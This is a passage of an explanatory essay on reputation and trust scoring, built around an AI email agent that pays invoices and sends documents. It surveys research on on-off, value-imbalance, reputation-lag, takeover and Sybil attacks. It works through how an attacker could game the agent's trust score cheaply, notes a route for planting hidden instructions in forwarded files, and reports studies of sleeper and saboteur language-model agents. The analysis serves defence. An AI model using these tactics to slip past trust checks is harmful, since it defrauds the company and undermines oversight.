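In Sobel's account, the future cheat has to provide something of value first, so the trusting party gets some benefit before the betrayal. The email agent's owner gets nothing from 98 thank-you notes. Counting only contacts that were worth something to the company, such as completed deliveries, would compensate it somewhat and raise the attacker's cost per contact.

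### Senders with a future to lose

A good reputation restrains a sender only if the sender wants to go on using it. Suppose that a genuine supplier makes a profit of g on each contact with the company and would lose all later business if it sent a false invoice. Cheating then costs it

δg + δ²g + δ³g + … = δg / (1 − δ)

With a profit of $20 per contact and a δ of 0.999, the supplier would give up future business worth almost $20,000 today to gain $5,000, so even an unscrupulous supplier would do better to stay honest. But if δ drops to 0.99, the future business is worth only $1,980 and the false invoice becomes tempting. A firm that expects to close within months has a similar incentive to cheat, like the monopolist in its last few towns.

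The one-time attacker loses a cent on every message and plans to collect only once, so it gives up nothing by ending the relationship. A score of 0.99 can therefore belong to a supplier with $20,000 at stake or to an attacker with nothing at stake, and the number of clean messages doesn't distinguish them. The size and regularity of the company's real business with the sender would be a better guide.

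Even senders who expect to keep interacting may not behave well forever. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied a long-lived player whose actions others can't observe directly. For example, a supplier can pack each order carefully or skimp, but its customers see only whether the goods arrive intact, which depends partly on luck. Some suppliers are careful by nature, while opportunistic ones would skimp if they could get away with it. The paper proves that, in any equilibrium, customers of an opportunistic supplier will eventually learn that it is opportunistic.

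The argument starts by assuming the opposite. If customers were sure that even opportunists always packed carefully, they would blame every broken delivery on bad luck. Skimping would then do no damage to a supplier's reputation, so an opportunist would skimp. Once customers have formed a settled opinion, each small lapse does almost no damage, but the lapses add up to a pattern that reveals the supplier as an opportunist. If customers could observe the packing perfectly, a single lapse would expose the opportunist at once, and Cripps and colleagues note that fear of this can keep it honest permanently.

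The theorem implies that customers will eventually find out a sender who cheats a little and often. It offers no protection against a patient attacker, who needs to cheat only once and leaves no trail of small lapses. The theorem also concerns the very long run and doesn't limit how long customers may take to find out. Until they do, as Cripps and colleagues acknowledge, a patient opportunist can profit greatly from its reputation.

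Unlike a trust score, customers in these models also allow for an opportunist's reasons to imitate an honest supplier. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) is closer to the email agent's case because it treats credibility as a mechanical public score and studies how a sender should manage it. An owner who considered the sender's incentives would expect trouble just after the 98th message, because that is where the threshold lies, but the formula has no term for those incentives.

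Cripps and colleagues suggest that models of lasting reputation need something to keep renewing the uncertainty about what kind of player one is facing, for instance the possibility that the type can change over time. Suppliers change when new owners buy them, when they run short of money, or when a thief takes over the mailbox. A clean record from two years ago may therefore not describe the current sender.

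## Can trust decay stop senders who alternate good and bad behaviour?

Trust decay is the usual remedy for stale records. TxRep applies it with each new message, while other systems multiply the weight of past contacts by a forgetting factor, λ, once per period. A λ of 1 means no decay, while with a λ of 0.9, a contact from ten periods ago keeps about a third of its original weight.

Decay should also help against senders who change their behaviour on purpose. In an on-off attack, a sender alternates good and bad behaviour to keep its trust score high enough that it can go on causing harm. Against the email agent, that could mean weeks of ordinary messages, one padded invoice, then more weeks of ordinary messages. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists on-off attacks among the hardest to detect and describes an attacker who restores trust just before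 attacking again.

### A hundred good acts and a hundred bad ones

The standard example comes from *A trust evaluation framework in distributed networks* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2006), which studies ad hoc networks. In these networks, nearby devices pass on each other's messages without central equipment, and a malicious device can drop the messages. In the example, a device behaves well 100 times, behaves badly 100 times, does nothing for a while, and then behaves well again.

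If the system never discounts old acts, the device's score stays at or above 0.5 through all 100 bad acts, because the earlier good ones still count in full. If the system discounts old acts quickly, the score falls sharply soon after the bad behaviour starts, but the attacker can restore it by waiting, because the bad acts lose weight too. The table applies the basic score to this example, with one act per period and a pause of 50 periods.

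| Stage | No forgetting (λ = 1) | Fast forgetting (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| After 100 good acts | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| After 10 bad acts | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| After 100 bad acts | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| After the pause | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| After 10 more good acts | 0.52 | 0.88 |

Without forgetting, the trust score gives old behaviour as much weight as new, so a sender could still receive the company's documents after ten bad acts in a row. But fast forgetting lets a sender with 100 bad acts nearly return to that level of trust after a pause and ten polite emails.

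Fast forgetting also caps every sender's score. With a λ of 0.9, a sender's whole record never weighs more than ten contacts, so even a perfect sender can't score above 0.92. To keep its threshold of 0.99 for invoices, the company would need a λ of about 0.99. A new sender would then need 390 clean emails to reach the threshold instead of 98. At a cent each, the extra emails would cost a patient attacker less than $3.

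### Forgetting that depends on the score

Sun and colleagues address this by making the forgetting factor, λ, depend on the current score, p. One version sets λ = 1 − p. A sender with a score of 0.9 then has a λ of 0.1, so its good record loses nine tenths of its weight each period, while a sender with a score of 0.1 has a λ of 0.9, so its bad record loses only a tenth. A simpler version uses a λ of 0.01 for scores above 0.5 and 0.99 for the rest.

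With the simpler version, waiting hardly helps the attacker. After the 100 bad acts and the pause, the attacker's basic score would be 0.02 instead of 0.49, and the attacker would need 33 good acts to bring it back above 0.5.

But above 0.5 the system discounts past bad conduct as fast as good. Two more good acts would remove almost all the effect of the 100 bad ones. A sender who alternated one good act with one bad act would be back above 0.5 before every bad act. No sender, however honest, could score more than about 0.67, since the score would reflect little beyond the latest contact. The remedy works against long spells of bad behaviour, but an attacker can avoid those.

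### Trust that falls faster than it rises

Behind the remedy is a more general rule, which is that trust should be slow to build and quick to lose. Kang and Wu (2014), in *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, turned it into a precise condition. In these networks, viewers' computers pass chunks of video to each other, and a malicious one can pass on corrupted chunks. Kang and Wu score each computer by

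trust = e^(−ρ × bad chunks) × good chunks / (good chunks + η)

where ρ sets the penalty for a bad chunk and η sets how slowly trust builds up. They call the score resistant to on-off attacks if ρ > ln(1 + 1/η). With η at 1, as in their simulations, each bad chunk must cut trust by more than half.

They offer a proof that, under this condition, any number of consecutive bad chunks lowers trust by more than the same number of good chunks would raise it. This is true when η is 1, but for larger values it holds only after a computer has delivered roughly η good chunks.

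In the simulation, the trust score of an attacker who corrupted half its chunks fell below 0.1 within ten interactions. Under a simple ratio of good chunks to all chunks, an attacker who corrupted one in five kept a score above 0.8.

The proof compares equal numbers of good and bad acts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who performs ten good acts for each bad one. The formula is much harsher than the condition suggests, because good chunks can't undo the penalty, and trust can never again exceed one half after one bad chunk.

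If bad behaviour never faded from the record, honest senders would lose their trust scores too. A supplier who slips once every 100 messages would have about three slips after 300 messages, and a score of at most 0.125. Kang and Wu therefore let bad chunks fade, but more slowly than good ones, so that computers with poor connections can recover. This also lets an attacker recover by waiting, though it takes longer.

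*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to teams of language-model agents that write code together. Some agents are "sleepers", which behave normally until a trigger appears. Every agent starts with a score of 1, and an unsafe act counts far more than a safe one. The system isolates any agent whose score drops below 0.3 and replaces it with a copy that has a clean memory and a fresh score.

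The DynaTrust tests mixed five ordinary coding tasks with each malicious trigger. DynaTrust blocked more than 86% of malicious acts, not counting those that the underlying model refused by itself. However, the sleeper agents attacked when a trigger appeared, without waiting for their trust scores to recover.

### One bad act for every ten good ones

A patient attacker can exploit even a steep penalty. Suppose that a good act adds 0.02 to a sender's score, a bad act subtracts 0.20, and the agent pays invoices for senders at 0.9 or above. A sender at 0.9 submits a padded invoice, and their score drops to 0.7. Ten polite emails bring it back to 0.9, and the sender can repeat this cycle indefinitely. At one message per working day, the agent would pay about 23 padded invoices a year.

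Alternating good and bad behaviour suits harm that could pass for a mistake, such as billing twice for the same delivery, because an owner who recognised the fraud would block the sender at once.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, work out the general case for scores with a forgetting factor. If q is the share of good acts and each bad act counts ω times as much as a good one, the score settles around

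q / (q + ω(1 − q))

The forgetting factor λ does not change the score's long-run value, because it multiplies the good and the bad evidence by the same amount, 1/(1 − λ), and cancels out. It affects only how quickly the score reaches that value. With ten good acts for each bad one, the score settles near 0.77 if bad acts count three times as much as good ones, and at 0.5 if they count ten times as much.

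Turned around, the formula gives the number of good acts that a sender needs for each bad one to stay at a threshold:

| Weight of a bad act (ω) | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 27 | 297 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 90 | 990 |

Heavier penalties make attacks rarer, which is useful, but attacks remain profitable when good acts are cheap. Even the 990 good acts in the bottom corner would cost only $9.90 at a cent each.

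These are long-run averages, but an attacker needs a high score only at the moment of attack. Fast forgetting lets the attacker regain that score with fewer good acts. With a λ of 0.9, a triple penalty for bad acts and a threshold of 0.8, eight good acts between attacks are enough, compared with 12 without forgetting.

The forgetting factor also seems to matter little against cruder opponents. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents negotiate over a series of games while one secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each game, the agents updated their trust in one another. They identified the saboteur 89.8% of the time without forgetting, 91.0% with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and 86.5% with a factor of 0.5. The fastest forgetting also led them to blame an innocent party most often, 3.9% of the time compared with 2.0%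 without forgetting. However, the saboteur had the same aim in every game, so the experiment didn't include an on-off attack.

### TrustGuard and sudden changes

A scoring system can also react to the change in behaviour itself. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, borrowed this idea from the controllers that keep industrial machinery steady, which respond to the current error, the accumulated error and the speed at which the error is changing. Their score for a computer in a peer-to-peer network is

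trust = α × current + β × history + γ × (current − history)

"Current" is the average rating in the latest period, and "history" is a weighted average over a fixed number of earlier periods. The value of γ is larger when behaviour worsens than when it improves.

In one of their experiments, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.05 for improvements and 0.2 for declines. A sender with a perfect history who suddenly behaves as badly as possible drops from 1 to 0.6 in one period, while a sender with the worst possible history who suddenly behaves perfectly rises from 0 to only 0.25.

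Srivatsa and colleagues measured success by the attacker's cost, defined as the long-run average of its behaviour minus its score. Behaving better than its score adds to an attacker's cost, and behaving worse reduces it. They simulated a network of about 1,024 computers in which attackers switched between good and bad behaviour every ten periods. With a plain average of ratings, the attackers' cost was close to zero. With TrustGuard, it increased with the length of the history used. The cost with a memory of five periods was 0.63 times the cost with ten, and with 15 periods it was 3.02 times the cost with ten.

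The memory is also the weak point, because an attacker who knows that it covers five periods will switch between good and bad behaviour every five periods, when the system no longer remembers anything earlier. Of the four attack patterns in the simulations, regular switching took the least effort. Switching at random intervals took 2.28 times as much, partly because a random attacker doesn't attack as soon as its reputation is high.

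Srivatsa and colleagues lengthen the memory without storing everything by summarising older periods more and more coarsely, so that eight numbers cover the last 256 periods. Any attacker could still erase its record of bad behaviour by waiting that long, which is about a year for an email agent that updates its scores every working day.

Long-run average cost is a suitable measure for attackers who keep switching between good and bad behaviour, but a single theft, however large, has almost no effect on it.

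### Redemption for honest mistakes

A system that never restored lost trust would stop repeat offenders, but it would also gradually exclude honest senders. In *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015) argue that a scoring system needs a redemption scheme, a way for senders to regain trust after unintentional, temporary errors. Attackers can abuse redemption by disguising their attacks as such errors. Chae and colleagues found that existing schemes couldn't tell the two apart. They designed one intended to distinguish them and tested it in a simulated wireless sensor network, where small devices relay measurements.

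A single bad act looks the same whether it is an honest fault or a deliberate attack, so any scheme that tries to tell them apart has to rely on the sender's behaviour over time. A supplier with a faulty invoicing system will fix it, while an on-off attacker will misbehave again once the score has recovered. This pattern becomes weaker the longer the attacker waits between attacks.

*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for household and industrial devices that rate the online services they use. Many earlier schemes keep ratings for a fixed length of time, so if a device seldom uses a service, its bad ratings can expire before the device uses it again. Ziauddin and colleagues instead keep a set number of the latest ratings, between five and 20 in their tests. They also multiply the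 score by a penalty that grows with each low rating, then average the result with the previous score, weighting the two equally.

They explain that weighting old and recent scores equally is a compromise. If old scores count for more, an occasional fault does less harm to an honest service, but attackers have more opportunity to exploit the system. Giving recent scores more weight catches attackers sooner but also wrongly flags more of the honest services.

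In 12 simulated on-off attacks, the attacker's score under the newer scheme was on average about 42% lower than under one earlier scheme and 44% lower than under another. The gap was largest, around 70%, when the attacker behaved badly for 30 seconds and then well for 70. It shrank to 2% and 10% when the attacker behaved well for 30 seconds and then badly for 70, because the earlier schemes gave recent ratings more weight and so already scored that attacker low.

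A patient attacker would do better than the simulated ones, which switched between good and bad behaviour on a timetable or at random, regardless of their scores. With the settings in the tests, one very low rating in a full window of 20 lowers a service's score with that device by about a fifth. The loss disappears when the rating leaves the window, so the attacker only has to space out its attacks.

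### Camouflage among raters

One theoretical result seems to suggest that senders who alternate good and bad behaviour are a minor worry. In *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016) found that camouflage attacks, in which someone is honest for a while to gain trust and then starts lying, are "far from the most harmful" of the attacks that change over time.

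In Wang and colleagues' model, advisors give a user positive or negative ratings of a third party, such as a seller. Wang and colleagues measure harm as the information the user loses, in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. They compare users by how well those users can judge afterwards whether a rating was true.

A "blind" user never finds out whether a rating was a lie, so an attacker gains nothing by building up trust first. If half the advisors are attackers who always lie, a blind user learns nothing from any rating. An "aware" user always finds out, so the first lie exposes the attacker for good, and the user can even learn from later lies by believing the opposite. An aware user therefore loses at most one bit of information in total to a camouflage attack, no matter how many ratings the attacker gives or when the lying starts.

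The most harmful attackers mix truth and lies from the beginning and always lie at least as often as they tell the truth. Even these attackers can't make ratings worthless to a user who is aware of the attack unless they vastly outnumber honest advisors. To make a series of five ratings worthless, at most one advisor in 32 could be honest.

The result is sound for advisors, but it doesn't carry over to the email agent. Wang and colleagues explicitly exclude camouflage by the party being rated, such as a seller who earns a good name and then cheats. Their measure also treats every lie as equally serious, so a false answer about opening hours counts as much as a false invoice for $5,000. It also gives the user full credit for learning from the first lie, although the company may already have lost its money by then.

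### What decay can't prevent

All these rules lower a score only after a bad act. An attacker who wants one large payment has no further use for the score once the agent has paid, so a penalty of 0.99 deters them no more than one of 0.02. Decay can limit how often a sender repeats the harm. It can also force an attacker to keep up the correspondence until the day of the attack, but software can do that with little effort.

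The system also has to notice the bad act. DynaTrust lowers an agent's score only if its auditors judge an instruction to be unsafe. If the email agent sends a confidential price list to the wrong person and nobody realises, the contact counts as a good one and the sender's score goes up. (Harm that comes to light late has a similar effect until then.)

Trust decay can hurt honest senders who have little reason to write. In *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, trust drifts towards 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. A supplier who invoices once a quarter would fall from 0.99 to 0.56 between invoices. Over the same 90 days, a bad sender with a score of 0.10 would rise to 0.45 without doing anything, so the gap between the two would shrink from 0.89 to 0.11. An automated attacker who writes every day would keep a high score.

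Some designs deliberately penalise silence. *A Trust-Centric Privacy-Preserving Blockchain for Dynamic Spectrum Management in IoT Networks* (Ye, Kang and colleagues, 2021) scores sensors that report whether a radio channel is free. A sensor that doesn't take part loses trust, slowly at first and then faster. Sharif's payment draft also deducts points for inactivity. Penalising silence makes sense in a network that depends on its members taking part, but it is unfair to a supplier that has nothing to invoice.

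Attackers can also use harsh penalties against other people. Where a system relies on reports from third parties, attackers can file false complaints, which is known as bad-mouthing. Kang and Wu respond by giving a computer's own experience more weight as it accumulates. In their simulation, false complaints about 80% of an honest computer's transactions pulled its score far from the truth when complaints and experience had equal weight, but the score stayed close to the truth with the adjustable weighting.

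Ziauddin and colleagues filter out raters who often disagree with the more reliable group. Their filter performed about as well as one of the earlier schemes in most tests with up to 60% malicious raters. But when only 10% were malicious, its error was almost 60% higher than that scheme's, partly because its scores rise slowly.

The company's agent keeps its own records, so a rival can't add false complaints to them directly. But the rival could send one of the company's suppliers a useful-looking document with hidden instructions inside. If the supplier forwards it in good faith, the message passes every authentication check and the agent records a bad act by the supplier. If bad acts count tenfold, one such file in every 90 messages is enough to stop an otherwise perfect supplier's trust score from staying above 0.9.

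Even without a rival, a supplier who makes one mistake in every 100 messages would settle at a trust score of about 0.91, well below the 0.99 needed for invoices.

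## What can attackers do when a score ignores stakes, context and delay?

Adjusting the forgetting factor changes how long a contact counts, but the basic score still treats all contacts alike. A thank-you note earns as much trust as an honest invoice for $5,000. The score also ignores what the contact was about, how long the company would take to discover any harm, and whether the same person still controls the account. An attacker can exploit each of these gaps.

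### Small deals, then a large fraud

Value imbalance, the general form of Sharif's "trust farming", means earning trust in low-stakes dealings and exploiting it in a high-stakes one. An attacker could send the email agent 98 honest invoices for $10 each and then a false one for $5,000. Even after the company discovers and records the fraud, the basic score is still 0.98, because 98 of the 99 invoices were honest. Yet only 16% of the money was honestly billed.

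Something similar may have happened on eBay in 2005. *Some eBay Users Abuse Auction Site's Feedback System, Professor Finds* (2007), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley, describes a seller whom researchers Jennifer Brown and John Morgan named the "landseller". He gained hundreds of feedback points by posting 304 offers, most of which sold for a penny, and lost $87.64 in total. When his score reached 598, he began offering plots of undeveloped land with opening bids of $2,200 to $6,000. His feedback had been 100% positive until then, but none of the land deals earned him positive feedback. This doesn't prove fraud, but it suggests that a reputation good enough for selling land was very cheap to build.

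The usual remedy is to weight each contact by its value and require more trust for larger sums. For example, the agent could pay an invoice without review only if it came to less than a tenth of everything the sender had honestly billed before. An attacker would then need more than $50,000 of honest trade to get a false $5,000 invoice paid without review. The rule disadvantages a new supplier whose first order is large, and a small supplier who occasionally gets a big job. It also works poorly for documents, which have no price.

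### Cheating in a simulated marketplace

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested value imbalance and several other attacks in a simulated marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. Of the sellers, 250 were honest, 250 cheated at random half the time, and 250 followed the strategy being tested. All sellers charged the same price for a given product, and an honest seller kept a quarter of it as profit. A cheater shipped nothing and kept the whole price, so one dishonest sale earned as much as four honest ones. Buyers did not learn that a seller had cheated them until 14 days later.

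In each run, the buyers used one of five systems to choose sellers:

- Tran and Cohen's system relies only on the buyer's own experience.
- The Beta Reputation System, which uses the same formula as the basic score, pools the reports of all buyers.
- TRAVOS uses similar mathematics, but buyers consult others only when they have too little experience of their own.
- Yu and Singh's system also turns to others only when needed, and it keeps uncertainty about a seller separate from distrust.
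- Basic Trunits, designed by Kerr and Cohen, treats trust as a deposit. A seller needs a certain number of trust units for each sale, depending on its value. The market operator holds them until the buyer reports back. An honest seller ends up with more units than before, while a cheater loses the deposit.

Kerr and Cohen tested these systems under favourable conditions. Buyers always told the truth, and in systems that used other buyers' reports, everyone could hear from everyone else.

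The value-imbalance attackers were honest in small sales and cheated in large ones, but kept the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum. The reputation-lag attackers were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. The re-entry attackers cheated from the start and kept replacing their accounts. The proliferation attackers delivered everything they sold, but crowded out competitors by offering the same goods through many accounts. The table gives the average attacker's profit as a percentage of the average honest seller's, over the last 500 of 1,000 simulated days.

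| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cheating | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Value imbalance | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
| Reputation lag | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Re-entry | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| Proliferation | 332% | 307% | 318% | 492% | 521% |
| All except proliferation | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

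A figure above 100% means that cheating is more profitable than honesty. Under the Beta system, this happens when cheats exploit value imbalance. The system looks sound against cheats who act at random, and designers often test against no other kind.

Basic Trunits resisted value imbalance because it ties gains and losses of trust to the value of the sale. But it gives new sellers some starting units, so an attacker can use those to cheat, abandon the account and open another. An honest seller with steady sales also accumulates more units than the business needs, and could use the surplus to cheat without hurting the business. Kerr and Cohen (2007) had presented Trunits as guaranteeing buyers a level of security, so they were candid in reporting the 578% in the last row.

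The attackers in that row didn't know which system they faced. They ran several attacks side by side from different accounts, and the accounts that failed made no sales. Kerr and Cohen also chose the attack settings arbitrarily and didn't tune them, so a determined attacker could probably do better. But two thirds of the sellers were cheats of some kind, more than most real markets would have. Each figure comes from a single run, although Kerr and Cohen report that results varied little between runs.

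### Trust earned on another subject

The basic score does not account for Jøsang's point that trust has a scope, so a sender can ask 98 polite questions about delivery dates and use the trust this earns to get an invoice paid. The landseller's penny sales were likewise little evidence of whether he would deliver the land.

eBay's score also mixed buying with selling, since both sides of a sale could earn feedback from it. In a sample of sellers from the early 2000s, between 22% and 38%, depending on the product, had started out mainly as buyers. Many probably had innocent reasons, like collectors who begin to sell once they own enough. Still, paying promptly for a toy says little about whether someone will ship a laptop.

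The remedy is to keep a separate score for each type of request. The sender of the 98 questions would then score 0.99 for questions but only 0.5 for invoices. However, each of an honest sender's scores would then rest on fewer contacts. A supplier with 99 clean contacts, split equally among questions, documents and invoices, would score 0.97 on each instead of 0.99 overall. A supplier that sends one invoice a month would need more than eight years to reach the threshold for invoices. The owner would be tempted to lower the threshold, which would also help attackers.

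Separate scores also depend on sensible categories. A "payments" category could include both a routine invoice and a much riskier request to pay into a new bank account.

### Harm that comes to light late

Reputation lag is the delay between a harmful act and its effect on the score. Suppose the company compares its payments with its deliveries at the end of each month. A sender with a score of 0.99 could submit a false $400 invoice on each of the month's 20 working days, and the agent would pay $8,000 before the score fell.

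Reputation lag can affect a system even if it relies only on direct experience. The email agent relies on its own records, but it can't record a fraud that the company hasn't noticed. In Kerr and Cohen's marketplace, buyers who relied on their own experience still had to wait 14 days, and the lag attack earned 139% of an honest seller's profit. *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013) lists such a system as unaffected because its users don't wait for other people's reports, which is too generous.

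*Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) studied the other source of delay, the time news takes to travel. In its model, 400 users talk to their contacts at random moments and share everything they know about an attacker. At each opportunity, the attacker can deal honestly with a user, cheat one or wait. Users refuse to deal with the attacker once they know of at least five more cheats than honest deals.

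If news travelled instantly, an attacker who only cheated would succeed five times in total. If it didn't travel at all, the attacker could cheat each user five times, or 2,000 times in total. Each honest deal that everyone hears about then allows one more cheat per user, so

maximum number of cheats = number of users × (honest deals + 5)

With 64 honest deals, the maximum is 400 × 69, or 27,600.

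Attackers who mixed honest deals with cheating at random gained only about one extra cheat per honest deal. Attackers did best by making all their honest deals first, waiting for news of them to spread and then cheating as fast as they could. News of a deal took 0.835 units of time on average to reach everyone, and very fast attackers who waited at least one unit came close to the maximum gain.

Sirur and Muller had already proved, in a formal version of the model, that no order is better for the attacker than dealing honestly, waiting, and then cheating. They start with any plan in which users accept every action, and swap a cheat with the honest action right after it. The good news then has more time to spread and the bad news has less, so the attacker's reputation can't be worse with any user. Repeating the swap eventually produces the order of deal, wait, cheat. The proof assumes that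 users give old and new acts equal weight, so trust decay is a partial defence. Working out whether a given number of cheats is possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly, but the attacker doesn't need a perfect plan because the simple order works well.

The attacker's speed mattered most in the simulations. Attackers did much better once they could act about as often as all the users combined held conversations, and the most successful ones acted far more often than that. Sirur and Muller say such speeds may be unrealistic where people communicate quickly, but possible where news takes hours, days or weeks to spread. They also argue that lag helped almost all the other attacks in Kerr and Cohen's marketplace. If so, the "reputation lag" row of the table understates the problem.

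The choice of victim mattered less. In networks with a few very well-connected users, slow attackers did slightly better by cheating people with few connections, who told fewer others about it. Fast attackers did worse with this strategy because they kept returning to victims who no longer trusted them. Where everyone had a similar number of connections, the choice made almost no difference. Attackers who could see which users still trusted them had a modest advantage, mostly at medium speeds, which is a reason not to show senders their own scores.

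Sirur and Muller suggest shortening the delay or limiting how often anyone can transact. The company could also have the agent hold each payment until someone has confirmed the delivery. This stops the false invoices but makes honest suppliers wait for their money.

A milder version uses the deposit from Basic Trunits. The agent pays at once, but the trust behind that payment can't support another until the company has checked the first. The attacker would get $400 instead of $8,000. An honest supplier who invoices weekly would usually have several unchecked invoices, and a person would have to approve all but the first.

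### Sellers who are about to leave

An attacker who deals honestly, waits and then cheats everyone destroys their own reputation, so this strategy suits a seller who is about to leave anyway. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) uses the term "sudden exit" for cheating as much as possible before leaving.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, looked for signs of this in the feedback histories of eBay sellers and found that sellers received a higher share of negative feedback just before leaving than over their whole careers. In an early analysis of the data, an average of 4.38% of a seller's last 25 ratings for sales were negative, compared with 1.61% over the seller's whole career. One seller had 22,755 positive ratings and 54 negative ones before her last 25 sales, which brought 11 more negatives.

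These figures are consistent with sellers exploiting their reputations before leaving, but a failing business might also ship late or run out of stock without intending to cheat anyone. Most of the departing sellers' last ratings were not negative. A rule that treated every sign of departure as fraud would therefore punish many honest sellers who were closing down.

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5% into a decline of 8%, which gives sellers who plan to stay a strong incentive to behave well. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster and had much less effect, and sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. A seller who has already lost a clean record seems to have less reason to protect their reputation. Even the first bad rating doesn't deter a seller who is about to leave, because it arrives after they have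 gone. Kerr and Cohen consider this problem extremely difficult to solve. Holding back part of the payment until after delivery would help, because the seller would still have something to lose.

### A good record under new control

A trust score belongs to an account, and the person behind the account can change. If a thief takes over a supplier's mailbox, the agent will treat the thief's first message as the supplier's 99th. The thief doesn't need to be patient because the supplier has already earned the trust. An owner can also hand over an account voluntarily, and a score that can get a $5,000 invoice paid is worth money to a buyer. (Software can change hands in the same way.)

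The remedy is to reset trust when control changes, but the company can't see who is typing. It can watch for indirect signs, such as new bank details, a new reply address or a change in the domain's registration. New bank details are the most useful sign because a thief who wants money usually needs it sent to a different account. But a thief who wants a confidential document can ask for it from the stolen mailbox and read the reply there, without changing anything that triggers a reset.

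Honest suppliers also change banks. After a full reset, a supplier would need another 98 clean contacts before the agent paid its invoices without review again. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) gives some idea of what a lost record costs. In a field experiment, an established dealer sold matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual identity and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established identity, by 8.1% of the selling price. The company could reduce the burden on honest suppliers by resetting only the score for payments, so that they could still ask questions and receive documents.

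### Honest to most, dishonest to a few

A sender can also behave well towards some people and badly towards others, which is known as conflicting behaviour. Dellarocas warns in *Mechanisms for Coping with Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior* that when sellers give some buyers worse service than others, ratings become less useful for predicting what a particular buyer will get.

Suppose 20 companies pool their records of a supplier, and each has had ten contacts with it. The supplier treats 19 of them honestly and sends the other ten padded invoices. The pooled score is 0.95, although the victim's own records would give 0.08. If the victim relied on the pooled score, its agent would keep sending documents to the supplier.

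Filters against false complaints can make this worse. Kerr and Cohen note that a later version of the Beta system discards reports that differ greatly from most others. The victim's complaint is true, but it also differs from most reports, so such a filter is likely to discard it.

Each company could rely mainly on its own experience, as buyers do in TRAVOS. But TRAVOS did worse than the Beta system against value imbalance, apparently in part because buyers with enough experience of their own stopped using other buyers' warnings. The companies could instead require a human check whenever one of them reports a supplier, but then a competitor could hold up an honest supplier's payments with a single false complaint.

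## What changes when one attacker controls many identities?

Most of the attacks described so far need only one account. In a Sybil attack, one attacker uses many identities that appear independent. The email agent keeps a score for each address and can't tell that a hundred addresses belong to the same person, so any limit on a sender applies to each address separately.

### A hundred accounts against one limit

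Suppose the owner guards against patient attackers by letting the agent pay each sender at most $500 a month without review. An attacker with one account can then steal $500 in the first month, while an attacker with 100 accounts can steal $50,000. The accounts build trust in parallel, so they all reach a trust score of 0.99 after the same twenty weeks. The 9,800 emails cost $98 at a cent each, and registering 100 domains might add about $1,000. The limit wouldn't block any of the payments, though a bookkeeper would probably wonder about 100 new suppliers.

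The attacker can also spread an attack across many accounts. If one account with 98 clean contacts sent 100 false invoices, its basic score would fall to about 0.5. If 100 such accounts send one false invoice each, each still scores 0.98 and can keep receiving documents. Heavier penalties for repeat offenders don't help, because no account sends more than one false invoice.

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Under the basic formula, any sender with more bad contacts than good ones scores below 0.5 and would score higher as a stranger. The re-entry attackers in Kerr and Cohen's marketplace profited from whitewashing under all five systems.

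Fake identities can vouch for one another as well. If the agent accepts introductions from senders at 0.99, the attacker needs to build up only one account, which can then introduce the other 99. (Fake accounts can also put pressure on people, for instance on a software maintainer to share control of a project.)

### Why a system can't count strangers

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave the attack its name, distinguishes entities, which are the real participants, from identities, which are what they present to others. A system can use a trusted authority, its own tests, or other members to learn that two identities belong to different entities. Without an authority, the only direct test is to set a task that one entity couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

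Douceur proves that such tests have severe limits:

- An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as 50 members.
- If the tests don't all happen at once, an attacker can pass them one after another and collect any number of identities.
- If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, ten colluding members can vouch for any number of fake ones.
- If 1,000 honest members test newcomers at different times and ten vouchers are enough, even an attacker with minimal resources can get 100 identities.

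Douceur concludes that a large network can't rule out Sybil attacks without an authority, because its members would need nearly equal resources and would all have to test everyone at the same time. The company can't make all its correspondents solve a puzzle simultaneously.

Some systems depend implicitly on an authority. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, which worked only while a central body controlled how people got addresses. Email depends on domain registrars in a similar way, but registrars will sell one customer any number of domains.

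The proofs are about guarantees, and charging for each identity doesn't guarantee that two senders are different people. But it can make an attacker's hundredth account cost more than it is worth.

### Newcomers have to pay their dues

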